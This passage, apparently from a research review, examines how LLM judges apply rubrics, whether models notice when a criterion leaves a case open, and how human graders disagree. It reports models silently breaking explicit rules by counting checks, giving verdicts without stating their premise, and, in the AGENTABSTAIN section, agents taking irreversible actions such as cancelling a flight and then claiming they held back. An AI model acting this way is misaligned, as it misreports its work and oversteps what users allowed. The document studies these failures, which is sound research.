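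On the summaries, editing the contested clauses raised agreement among the judges from 0.58 to 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The control edits left it at 0.57, so the gain depended on which clauses were edited. But the judges agreed with the experts' ratings no better than before, with a correlation of 0.50 under the original rubric and 0.49 under the edited one. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. On all three datasets, the judges agreed slightly less with people after edits to the contested clauses than after the control edits, though chance could explain the differences.

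Han and Kim offer a convincing explanation. An editor model that is told only that judges disagree about a clause has no way to determine which reading the human raters had in mind. It picks one, and the judges follow. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and a few human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. For example, if five judges split on the Colfax film, McDonald can see that there is something to decide. He wouldn't see this if the clause had been rewritten so that all five answered "yes".

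The same experiment gives a little evidence on whether breaking a criterion into parts helps by itself. When the rubric was presented as a list of separate clauses but otherwise unchanged, the judges agreed slightly less with each other on the summaries, and no more with the experts.

### Fidelity to the rubric

A judge can have a good rubric and not use it. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, looked for this in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult chatbot queries. Four judge models compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. If the rubric produced the verdict, the five scores should predict it.

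The prediction is a linear regression:

*o* = β₀ + β₁*f*₁ + β₂*f*₂ + … + β₅*f*₅ + ε.

Here *o* is the overall verdict on a five-point scale, each *f* is the judge's own score on one criterion, and each β is the weight that makes the predictions fit best. The error ε is whatever the scores don't explain. Feuer and colleagues also fitted a more flexible version with squares and products of the scores, which can capture a rule like "style matters only if the answer is correct". They then reported the share of the variation in verdicts that neither version explained:

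| Judge model | Unexplained share |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning first | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, no reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning first | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, no reasoning | 87–91% |

Scores on most pairs of criteria were also correlated above 0.93. Good answers are often good in several ways, so some correlation is legitimate, but these correlations are so high that the judges were probably recording the same impression under several criteria.

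Some of the unexplained variation may come from judges following instructions. Their prompt told them to consider which criteria mattered most for each question, so a judge might put more weight on correctness for a maths problem and on style for a poem. A regression with fixed weights would count part of that as unexplained. But if the five scores are nearly equal, changing the weights hardly changes the total, so this can't explain much of the variation. The judges in this study are also old, and three of the four were cheap or small models even in 2025. Current models may well follow a rubric more closely.

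The benchmark's published rankings don't show this problem. Arena-Hard Auto converts the verdicts into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. The criterion scores explained almost all of the variation in those ratings, even for judges whose individual verdicts they explained poorly.

Pan and colleagues recommend having a program add up the scores, so that the total follows from the rubric. The judge then only has to get the separate checks right, and models are fairly good at this. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a small open model agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of 664 yes/no checks. But if errors were independent, a judge this accurate would get ten checks in a row right only about a third of the time (0.893¹⁰ ≈ 0.32). A mistake or two may not matter much in a weighted sum, but a single mistake can change the verdict if every check must pass.

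The wording of a check can cause errors too. One of Han and Kim's criteria passes a reply only if it does *not* ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a reply consisted of follow-up questions and therefore failed, then recorded it as a pass. It would probably be safer to ask "Does the reply ask for more information?" and have the program reverse the answer.

But a program can't fix the high correlations. If the judge's five scores all repeat the same impression, their sum follows the rubric exactly but contains no more information than a single overall score.

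### Match with the quality meant

The most striking evidence against rubrics comes from *Aligning Autoresearch*, a paper from Meta (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took good computer science papers, removed one section from each, such as the introduction, and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. A judge model then compared the replacement with the expert's original. The researchers assumed that a good judge should usually prefer the original.

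Writing the criterion down made the judge's already poor verdicts worse. When the judge only had to say which version was better, it chose the model's text 63.5–84.6% of the time, depending on which models wrote and judged. When it used a standard rubric, which GPT-5.6 generated for each missing section, it scored the model's text higher every time.

This is because the rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that the section should convey. A model that crams the whole paper into its introduction scores well on such a list, while an expert who leaves most of it for later loses points. It is easy to write checks for what a paper contains but harder to write them for knowing what to leave out, which is a large part of writing well.

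The remedy was to learn the rubrics from examples. A model revised the instructions for generating rubrics, each time using cases where the expert's text had scored too low, and kept the version that scored the experts' text highest relative to the model's. On held-out papers, the expert's text went from scoring 4.2 lower than the model's, on average, to scoring 2.76 higher. The new rubrics rewarded writers for keeping each section to its purpose and choosing details carefully.

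This shows that a rubric can rank the experts' text above the model's, but not that it measures how good the writing is. The procedure rewarded any rubric that ranked human text above model text, so the resulting rubric could be detecting human authorship instead. Li and colleagues told the optimizer to look for real differences in quality and not "superficial tells", but nobody can be sure that it did. The held-out set also contained only five papers.

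The human evidence is indirect. Meta trained a model to score well on the learned rubrics, and the researchers then compared its writing with the untrained model's without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model 16 times to 2 on sections of their own papers, and 19 times to 1 on continuations of stories. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) contrasts these 38 judgments with one researcher's claim to have "solved the AI slop problem". The lopsided results suggest that the rubrics contain something readers care about. But the comparison was with an untrained model, so it can't show that learned rubrics train a better writer than standard ones. No one checked the rubrics' individual verdicts against those of independent readers, either.

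Exam marking is a less dramatic example of the same problem. In *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026), a model that marked answers directly agreed with the human marker more closely than a pipeline that split the marking into steps did.

Some evidence also favours rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that they helped smaller judge models match human preferences. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared verdicts with and without a rubric more directly. It tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. Without a rubric, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 46% of pairs, which is no better than guessing. With the rubric the researchers had used, it agreed on 60%. Four other models gained 1 to 15 points. With only 92 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about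 10 points, but it is encouraging that all five models improved.

Even 60% is a poor result, and the other models did worse. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Part of the trouble is that models don't follow the rubric faithfully. Each proposal answered a question about some research problem, and the rubric told judges not to focus on how well it answered. When two proposals answered the same question, Fable 5's explanations suggested that how well they answered it had driven its choice 42% of the time. Deleting the question from the prompt evidently worked better than that instruction, since models then did 17 points better on those pairs, though there were only 18 of them.

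The rubric didn't help the human judges much either. Researchers working alone with it agreed with each other's preferences only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues then had them discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Among judgments that the researchers called strongly confident, agreement with colleagues outside the discussion rose to 68%. Keeping only pairs of proposals with a clear gap in scores, and limiting how often any one proposal appeared, raised the estimate to 77%, the human figure used for comparison with the models. A different estimate, using only the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83%. The models are therefore compared with human judgments on the clearest cases, after discussion. A reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal, and doubted that they or the models had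 enough to form a considered opinion.

### What happens when people judge by parts

Psychologists have compared overall judgement with judgement by parts for decades, and two well-known results seem to conflict. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger, Connelly and Ones, 2013) pooled studies in which experts and formulas used the same information about applicants. The formulas' predictions correlated 0.44 with later job performance, and the experts' overall judgements correlated 0.28. Job performance is a better test than agreement with another judge because it is close to what an employer means by "qualified".

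Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, found that analysis can also make judgments worse. Students tasted five strawberry jams that a panel of experts had already ranked. The ratings of students who just tasted and rated the jams correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam.

The two results are compatible because they concern different steps. The formulas combined information that somebody had already chosen as relevant, which arithmetic does more consistently than a person. The students had to identify the relevant features themselves, and probably wrote down whatever was easiest to put into words. GPT-5.6 seems to have made the same mistake when it listed things an introduction should mention. This suggests letting a program combine the scores, but being suspicious of checks that a model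 made up on the spot. The jam study was small, though, and it tested students rather than models, so the analogy is only suggestive.

### Longer instructions and looser ones

A long prompt can look like an operationalized criterion without being one. In 2025, DOGE used a language model to find contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel, and ProPublica published the prompts that June. The prompts were much more elaborate than Fox's single question about DEI, setting out levels of distance from patient care, with a bedside nurse at the closest level, and listing types of contract to keep or cancel.

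But the list's terms were as open as the original question. The model was supposed to mark a contract for cancellation if the service was several layers removed from veterans' care, or if the department's own employees could easily do the work. It had no instructions for counting layers and no information about what the employees could do. The list also included DEI without defining it. The tool flagged a contract, later cancelled, for maintaining a gene sequencer used in cancer research, which could be counted as one layer from a patient or three. The extra instructions gave the model more places to use discretion and made the result look more rigorous than it was.

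MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, improved its LLM judges by making their rubrics less mechanical. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 of these judges, each of which looks for one kind of failure in the company's AI output, such as factual errors or flattery, and sends suspect cases to analysts. On 2,482 test cases, the original judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were real problems. The revised judges raised 88 flags, of which 43 were real problems, so the share of flags that were correct rose from 0.6% to 49%.

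The old rubric for flattery treated three phrases of praise in a short span as excessive. It wrongly flagged replies that praised a student for something specific and then corrected the next point, as a good teacher would. Under the new rubric, praise is excessive only if it dominates the reply and crowds out the teaching. The new rubric still includes a count, now five phrases, but only to support a conclusion that should be obvious on a careful first reading. It relies less on counting and more on an overall impression, which is closer to what the company's staff meant by flattery.

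It is hard to know how much of the gain came from the rubrics, because MagicSchool changed three things at once. It also picked the best judge model for each type of failure, and for most types it ran the judge up to five times and raised a flag only if every run found a failure. Rohlfs and colleagues report that in an early trial on three of the judges, repeated runs alone reduced flags by about 40%, far less than the final drop. The judge for reading level went from flagging 11% of cases to none with a single run, so repetition can't explain that change, but the judge's model may have changed along with its rubric. The team's records suggest that the rubrics were the main cause.

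The team also chose its final settings using the same test cases it reported results on. It checked the old flags partly by fixed rules but the new ones entirely by hand. The improvement is too large for these problems to explain all of it. The results don't show how many moderate failures the new judges miss. The judges caught all 570 failures in a second test set, but the team had written those to be blatant.

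Some of the new rubrics also tell the judge to pass a reply if the violation is a judgement call, which settles every borderline case in the reply's favour. This makes sense for a queue that analysts have no time to read. Rohlfs and colleagues say that their approach of letting doubtful cases through would be wrong for front-line moderation, where a missed case can hurt a child.

### An experiment that would settle it

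None of these studies compares the same judge with and without a rubric on a large set of cases where the requester's own view is known. Such an experiment is feasible. Twenty people who regularly apply a vague criterion, such as editors, recruiters and grant officers, could each judge 50 real cases by their own standard, then judge them again a month later. They should not see a rubric first, because it might change their standard. The second round would show how consistent each person is, which limits how closely any judge could be expected to match them.

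Several judge models would then decide the same 1,000 cases under five conditions:

1. The bare criterion.
2. The criterion plus background text as long as a rubric, which adds no checks.
3. A rubric that the model writes for itself.
4. The same rubric after the requester has corrected it on ten practice cases.
5. The ten practice cases with the requester's verdicts, but no rubric.

The background text is a control, like Han and Kim's control edits, because a longer prompt might change the verdicts whatever it contains. If the model's own rubric produces better verdicts than the background text, writing the criterion down helps in itself. If only the corrected rubric does, the benefit comes from what the requester added. If the practice cases work just as well without a rubric, the rubric doesn't make the verdicts more accurate, though it may still be worth having so that people can check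 them.

In both rubric conditions, the judge should give an overall verdict in one run. In another, it should score each rubric item and a program should add up the scores. Comparing the two runs would show whether a rubric was bad or the judge ignored a good one. With 1,000 cases, the margin of error on each accuracy figure would be about 3 points, or somewhat more because each person's cases resemble one another. Tracking how the recruiters' hires performed would test the recruiters' own standard as well as the judges.

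The cases on which a requester changed their mind between the two rounds need a separate analysis. No judge can match both answers, so accuracy means little for these cases. If the rubric makes the judges unanimous on them anyway, it is making open cases look settled, and researchers who measured only consistency would count that as a success.

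## Do models notice when a criterion runs out, and do they say so?

A judge must notice that the criterion doesn't settle the case before it can respond by asking a question, declaring a premise or declining. Pan and colleagues built the benchmark TradeoffBench to test whether models notice this. Its cases are artificial because it is hard to tell on real ones whether a model overlooked a conflict or misread the texts.

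Each case is a pair of answers to an easy question, such as whether 66 or 11 is larger. A program wrote the answers, so it is known which of five checks each one passes: whether it is correct, includes two required facts, follows a set format, stays within a word limit and contains a particular word. In one pair, both answers are correct, follow the format and contain the word, but only answer A includes both facts and only answer B is within the word limit.

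Under the prompt's rule, an answer won if it did better on at least one check and worse on none. If the answers matched on every check, the model had to reply "EQUAL". If each did better on something, as in the example, it had to reply "UNDERDETERMINED". The prompt also banned adding weights, priorities or a majority rule. Of the 4,200 pairs, 2,566 had a clear winner and 289 were exact ties. Both groups were controls that tested whether a model could apply the rule at all. The other 1,345 pairs were conflicts.

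### Judging by an explicit rule

In the main test, the models saw only the five results, such as "same, A only, same, B only, same", and not the answers themselves, so there was no text to misread. Six open models, answering without written reasoning, got every control right but picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the conflicts.

| Model | Conflicts where it picked a winner | Same winner after swapping A and B |
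|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 1,091 (81%) | 176 |
| Qwen3-8B | 345 (26%) | 72 |
| Phi-4-14B | 301 (22%) | 165 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 237 (18%) | 62 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 140 (10%) | 102 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 119 (9%) | 0 |

Swapping A and B helps explain these choices. GLM-4-9B mostly chose whichever answer came first, and in 766 conflicts it answered "A" both times. Across the six models, only 577 of the 2,233 choices, about a quarter, stayed with the same answer after the swap. In all 577, that answer was ahead on more checks. In the 518 conflicts where each answer was ahead on the same number of checks, no model chose the same answer in both orders. The models seem to have counted checks and chosen the answer ahead on more of them, which was expressly forbidden in the prompt, although their outputs can't prove that they worked this way internally.

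Letting models reason before they answered almost stopped them from picking a winner when checks conflicted. Of all the possible combinations of results on five checks, 180 are conflicts. Pan and colleagues gave each conflict to three models in both orders and three formats, with three runs of each, for 9,720 judgments. The models picked a winner in 2,075 of them with reasoning off and in 2 with reasoning on. With reasoning on, they also got every control right, so they weren't declining to pick a winner every time. In one of the two errors, the model overlooked a result. In the other, it noted that the checks split four to one and named the majority's winner anyway.

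With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B picked a winner in 79% of conflicts when the results came as a list of labels, but in 8% when they came as a table.

So models can recognize an open case, at least when someone has defined what makes a case open and supplied the scores, but most real requests include neither a definition nor scores.

### Judging without a rule

Pan and colleagues also asked the six original models which answer was better overall. On 849 of the conflicts, the models picked a winner 97–100% of the time, although they could have answered "TIE". The prompt allowed only a label, so this doesn't show whether they would have explained their choice.

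OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, a much stronger model, read the answers themselves with reasoning on and judged 200 conflicts in both orders. Under the explicit rule, it picked no winners in 400 judgments. Two smaller reasoning models picked 31 and 84 winners, so applying the rule while reading the text is evidently harder than applying it to ready-made scores.

Without the rule, GPT-6.1-sol had to compare the answers on each check and then give an overall assessment. It could explain its assessment and could still choose "UNDERDETERMINED", which it did 220 times without an instruction to do so. It picked a winner 176 times, even though its own comparisons showed advantages on both sides each time. Here too, the number of checks favoring each answer seems to have mattered. When the checks split evenly, it picked a winner in 10 of 172 judgments. When they didn't, it picked one in 166 of 228, always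 the answer that was ahead on more checks.

Counting checks can be a reasonable way to decide. Someone who lists five checks without weights may well want them to count equally, and few people would object to the winner of a four-to-one split. But the count depends on how the author happened to divide up the criterion, as it did for Ortiz and Brandt. The requester therefore needs to know that the judge decided by counting, and GPT-6.1-sol usually didn't say so.

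Pan and colleagues found a stated premise in only 52 of the 176 verdicts, and in 33 of those the premise was about the number of checks. Another 5 verdicts were unclear. The remaining 119 had no stated premise, which makes them silent value completions. Some of these had no explanation at all. Others included a description of how the answers did on each check, or an overall preference with no stated basis.

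The rule may not account for the whole difference between 0 winners and 176, because the output format changed along with the instruction. The model returned only a verdict under the rule, but without the rule it also listed its comparisons and could explain them.

### Judging real answers

A smaller experiment kept the format the same. It used MultiPref, the dataset from which Pan and colleagues had inferred people's weights. Four people had rated each pair of answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Pan and colleagues selected 73 pairs for which all four gave the same verdict on each quality, either that a particular answer was better or that neither was. In 23 of these pairs, one answer was better on one quality and worse on another. GPT-6.1-sol saw each pair in both orders and could always defer or explain its verdict.

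In one version of the test, the model received the people's scores and only had to combine them. It picked a winner in 36 of 45 conflicts without a rule and in none of 46 with the rule. Nothing else changed, so the rule must have made the difference. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, picked a winner in all 44 conflicts without the rule and in none with it.

GPT-6.1-sol also stated its premises much more often here. It stated one in all 36 verdicts on the people's scores and, when it scored the answers itself, in 29 of its 36 verdicts on conflicts. A false statement in a real answer may give a model more to say about priorities than a missing word in an arithmetic exercise. These figures are rough because there were only 23 conflicts, but they suggest that the high rate of silence on TradeoffBench may not carry over to ordinary text.

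An explicit rule doesn't help if the model's scores hide the conflict. When the models scored the 23 pairs themselves under the rule, they still picked many winners:

| Model | Winners picked | Usable judgments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 16 | 45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 | 46 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35 | 46 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25 | 29 |

None of these verdicts broke the rule. Each time, the model scored one answer higher on at least one count and lower on none, although four people had seen advantages on both sides. A program that combined the scores, as Pan and colleagues recommend, would have picked the same winners.

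The halo effect is one possible cause, since a model that rates its favourite higher on everything has no conflict to report. Pan and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### When "conflicting" is one of the answers

Fact-checking offers a similar test with real claims, since the evidence about a claim can conflict. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four models claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset, and evidence that people had collected. The models could answer that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts or is insufficient. The prompt included a detailed description of when to answer "conflicting", an instruction not to reduce such cases to one side, and three worked examples.

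Even so, the models picked a side on 21–48% of the 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, compared with 59–64% under a neutral prompt that only named the four options. Detailed instructions clearly helped, but much less than the explicit rule helped the reasoning models on TradeoffBench. One likely reason is that Xu switched reasoning off or kept it to a minimum. Another is that the models had to decide whether a qualification was important enough to count as conflicting evidence.

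One example is the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. According to the evidence, they don't in healthy people, but there is a qualification about people with lung disease who wear N95 masks for a long time. A panel of three older models answered that the evidence refutes the claim, with an average confidence of 0.96, so a system that escalates only low-confidence verdicts would not have sent the case to a person. Whether the qualification makes the evidence "conflicting" is debatable, and Xu acknowledges that nobody has independently checked the dataset's labels for this category.

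Xu then asked the models, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence on each claim pointed both ways. Two models passed the checks that Xu had set in advance for this test. They answered yes for about two-thirds of the claims with conflicting evidence on which they had earlier picked a side, but for under 12% of the claims on which picking a side was correct. These two models could therefore often identify the conflict when asked directly, even though their earlier verdicts had not reflected it.

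The models also picked a side at roughly similar rates when the evidence was insufficient. So they seem to have a general tendency to give a verdict, not only when evidence conflicts.

Other attempts to let judges decline to give a judgment have had mixed results. Rao and Callison-Burch offered a "cannot assess" option on yes/no checks, and no judge model used it. But they described the option as being for missing evidence and asked judges to use it rarely, so judges had little encouragement to report a vague criterion. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for judges that handle both images and text, added an "N/A" option for cases judges can't properly assess. Two models chose it about half the time in one group of tests. When models gave a score instead, the scores were as unreliable as before.

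A model can give marks similar to people's without abstaining as they do. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), doctors abstained more often as the questions got harder. The two models whose marks were closest to the doctors' never abstained.

### Asking before answering

Models that aren't acting as judges show the same gap between recognizing a problem and mentioning it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions like "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly flagged 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply given the question to answer, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time.

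This is weaker evidence of recognition than Xu's, because many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so an "ambiguous" label from them says little about whether they noticed any ambiguity. Su and Cardie also found that adding relevant documents to the prompt made models ask even less. That could matter for LLM judges, whose prompts nearly always include a document.

Newer models rarely ask either. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 requests sent to a commercial assistant, over half of which left out something important. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked a follow-up question on fewer than 11% of the incomplete requests, and larger models did no better. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also tended to answer immediately when given no hint that a query was ambiguous,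 often based on a wrong assumption.

A chatbot that answers before asking for missing details often does little harm. Someone who asks for a laptop recommendation without giving a budget can still add it after seeing a few suggestions. The habit is riskier in a model used as a judge, because when software collects the verdicts, usually nobody reads each one.

### Agents that should stop

Holding back matters even more when a model can take actions, because some actions are hard to undo. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments, with tools for jobs like sending emails, deleting files and transferring money. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail. The model should carry out the first task, but the changed detail makes it wrong to carry out the second, so the model should refuse or ask.

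A model passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random scores at most 25%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have done but correctly held back on only 59.1% of the others. A model that was good at completing tasks was not necessarily good at holding back. Each model attempted each task only once, so a difference of a few points between two models means little.

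Liu and colleagues separate three ways of failing to hold back:

- In 19.7% of attempts, the model neither stopped nor raised the problem.
- In 17.8%, it did not take the critical action but never told the user that it was refusing or needed an answer.
- In 2.6%, it took the action and then said that it had held back. Some models cancelled a flight, for example, before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other.

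It is less clear how much this reveals about vague criteria. The closest of the benchmark's eight categories is ambiguous instructions, such as "Clean up my Gmail", which could mean archiving, deleting or unsubscribing. No model passed more than 53.3% of these pairs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed only a third. The category for conflicting constraints is less relevant because it covers requests that nothing could satisfy, whereas a vague criterion allows too many verdicts. Most of the other categories concern broken or missing tools, missing or contradictory information, and dangerous actions. None covers a subjective standard like "qualified".

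The scoring also gives no credit for stating an assumption. A model that archived the old emails and explained that it had taken "clean up" to mean archiving would fail, because Liu and colleagues accept only a refusal or a question. This strictness makes sense for deletion, but archiving is easy to reverse, and many users would probably prefer it to a question.

### Subjective standards

There is much less research on subjective requests. *What Did They Mean?* (2026), one of the few studies to come close, looked at 72 model responses to ambiguous social situations, such as a date who laughed all evening and then left without mentioning another meeting. Only 9 responses left the uncertainty unresolved, while 29 settled on a single account of what had happened or what the other person meant. The sample is small, and advising a worried friend is different from judging a job applicant, but the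 same preference for a definite answer seems to appear here.

Subjective standards are hard to study because there is often no correct answer to check against. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) points out that clarifications of subjective attributes have no ground truth. A researcher can verify that "Who played Annie?" has several answers, but it is harder to show that a judge should have asked what "qualified" means, and harder still to show that it asked the right question.

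Researchers also have to decide what counts as abstaining. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) includes a grading prompt that accepts the reply that a subjective question has no single objective answer. Even a general warning that "DEI is subjective and people may disagree" would pass. Pan and colleagues used a stricter coding, which requires the reply to connect the verdict to some priority or reason. A model trained to satisfy the looser standard might learn to add a disclaimer to everything.

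The experiments also make it easier than usual to notice that a criterion doesn't settle a case. TradeoffBench and MultiPref name the separate qualities, so a model can see them conflict as soon as it has scored them. "Relates to DEI" is a single phrase, so a judge has to think of the possible readings itself before it can notice that they give different answers about a film. None of these studies measures how often models do that when they screen real grants or applicants, or whether they still do it on the thousandth description, with 120 characters for the answer.

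## Does a human judge settle what the model could not?

When a model hands over a case that its criterion doesn't settle, the person who receives it sometimes knows how to settle it, as the people who wrote Facebook's nudity rule would have. More often, the case goes to a reviewer or colleague who has read the same criterion and knows no better than the model how to fill its gaps. That person then has to use as much discretion as the model would have.

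### How annotators use the room they have

Buyl and colleagues studied what people do with discretion in two public datasets for training chatbots to be safe: the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and PKU-SafeRLHF. In both, human annotators had compared pairs of replies and chosen the better one. The researchers took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and had GPT-4o decide which reply, if either, followed each principle better. Every pair then falls into one of three groups:

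- There is consensus if at least one principle favours one reply and no principle favours the other.
- There is conflict if some principle favours each reply.
- There is indifference if no principle favours either.

Under consensus, the annotator has no discretion. In a conflict, they have to decide which principle takes priority, and under indifference they can choose for any reason. Conflicts made up 15–20% of the pairs, and the rest were consensus or indifference. A longer list of principles probably wouldn't help much, because a new principle that resolves indifference in some pairs can also create conflicts in others.

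When the principles agreed on which reply was better, human annotators still chose against them 28.9% of the time in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4o did so less than 1% of the time in both datasets, but it had also decided which reply each principle favoured, so its low rate mostly reflects consistency between its own judgments.

This affects the human figures too, because they measure how often annotators departed from GPT-4o's reading of the principles, and GPT-4o may have been wrong about which reply was crueller. The annotators had never seen the 21 principles, which came from a different project, and Anthropic had largely let them decide for themselves what "harmful" meant. One principle in favour and twenty indifferent counts as a consensus, so an annotator could go against it by preferring the better-written reply, without breaking any instruction. Buyl and colleagues call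 these choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh for many of them.

Two models that had no part in setting the reference also went against it less often than people did. The rates were 9.3% and 6.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 15.6% and 7.7% for DeepSeek-V3. The models may have followed the principles more closely than the annotators did, or LLMs may interpret principles similarly.

When principles conflicted, the HH-RLHF annotators sided most with rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They gave low priority to being helpful or obedient and to protecting free speech, though no principle won or lost every time. Buyl and colleagues used these results to rank the annotators' priorities, much as chess ratings rank players from their games, and ranked each model's priorities the same way. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordered a little over a third of the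 pairs of principles differently from the annotators. DeepSeek-V3 ordered about half differently, as a random ranking would. Handing a conflict from one of these models to a person would therefore often change which principle wins, but the principles don't determine which should.

People's rankings of principles also depend on what they are asked. PKU-SafeRLHF records both which reply people judged safer and which they judged better overall. The rankings implied by these two sets of judgments differed on 32% of the pairs of principles, while the three models' rankings differed from the overall one on only 16–25%. So a model that refers a case to people and asks "which is safer?" may get a different answer than if it had asked "which is better?", even from the same pool of people.

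### It matters which person answers

Those datasets treat the annotators as one group. Pan and colleagues looked at individuals, using MultiPref, where four people had rated each pair of answers on three qualities and overall. A program picked whichever answer was better on at least one quality and worse on none, first using one person's own scores and then using the average scores of the other three. The researchers compared both picks with that person's overall preference.

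They counted errors on the 2,707 comparisons where the person had a preference and the program found a winner both times. With the person's own scores, the program contradicted that preference 16 times, or 0.6%. With their peers' scores, it did so 780 times, or 28.8%. Tossing a coin would have been wrong about 50% of the time.

Averaging was not the cause, since using a single peer's scores instead raised the error rate by 29 points on the 2,175 comparisons that allowed this test. The result was also not due to a few unusual people, since 73 of the 80 did better with their own scores than with their peers' average, and the other seven did equally well with either.

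The program uses no weights, so these errors can't come from a dispute over how much truthfulness should count. In each of the 780 cases, the peers on average rated the answer the person had rejected better on at least one of the three qualities and worse on none. The person and the peers disagreed about what the answers were like. Some of the gap is probably due to the halo effect, though, which makes people's own scores seem to explain their choices better than they do.

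This can greatly change when a model should defer. In the earlier example, the person consulted was right 95% of the time, and the model did better to defer whenever its own verdict was less than 70% likely to be right. If the model instead consults a colleague who matches the requester 71% of the time, the threshold drops to 46%, so on a yes/no question it should never consult the colleague.

The peers may still have been right, because the test only measures agreement with one particular person. That test is appropriate when the criterion belongs to that person. An employer hiring an assistant wants someone she would call qualified, so another manager's judgment is a poor substitute for hers. But a platform that removes "toxic" posts presumably cares about its users in general, and three of them may represent the others better than one does. A model needs to identify whose standard the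 criterion refers to before it passes a case to a human judge.

### Three examiners and one regulation

Training and a detailed rule usually reduce this kind of disagreement. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners for the Thai bar exam graded the same 15 essay answers. Each examiner had the question, a model answer and the official grading regulation, and couldn't see the others' marks. Under the regulation, an answer with the correct conclusion earns 0–1 points if its reasoning is "unusable", 5–6 if it is "acceptable", 7–8 if it is "good" and 9–10 if it is "very good".

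One question was about when a company is bound by its director's actions. In three of the answers, the candidate reached the right conclusion on one part of it but cited only the general rule, section 1023 of the code. They left out section 1023/1, the exception for people who deal with the company in good faith, which decides the case. The regulation doesn't specify how serious such an omission is. The table gives the marks, with those of three leading models in the last column.

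| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5, 6, 5.5 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7, 5.5, 7 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5, 6, 5.5 |

All the examiners accepted that the conclusion was correct. For the first answer, examiner A classed the reasoning as unusable, while B and C called it good. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that all six graders had noticed the omission and disagreed only about what it meant, so rereading the essay would not have helped.

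Harsh marking alone doesn't explain A's scores. On the other 12 answers, A averaged 5.5, B 6.3 and C 6.1. The examiners' agreement on those 12 was 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and the three models' was 0.79. Adding the three disputed answers cut the examiners' agreement to 0.36, but the models' only to 0.77. The examiners agreed well where the regulation specified what to do.

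The three examiners had written the exam questions and model answers, but they hadn't settled how many points an answer should lose for the missing section. The committee that issued the regulation could settle this in a sentence, for example by capping such answers at 5 points. Until it does, a candidate's mark can depend on who grades the paper. The three questions are worth 30 points together and the usual pass mark is 15, so the four to seven points between A and the others could easily decide whether someone passes.

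The researchers also gave the answers to 23 more models. Of the 26 models, 22 gave the disputed answers average marks in or near B and C's range, and three gave averages between that range and A's marks. One small model, GPT-5.4 Nano, came close to A's marks but did not give them consistently, and no model adopted A's reading. Someone who saw only the models' marks might conclude that the regulation was clear. Choosing a judge model by its agreement with a panel of people makes this more likely, because a model that shared A's reading would agree less with the panel and so be less likely to be chosen.

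The human panel therefore showed that the regulation was open, which 26 models had not. It showed this only because three people graded each answer. If the models had escalated the first answer to one examiner, they would have received a 1, a 7 or an 8, with no sign that another examiner would have given a very different mark.

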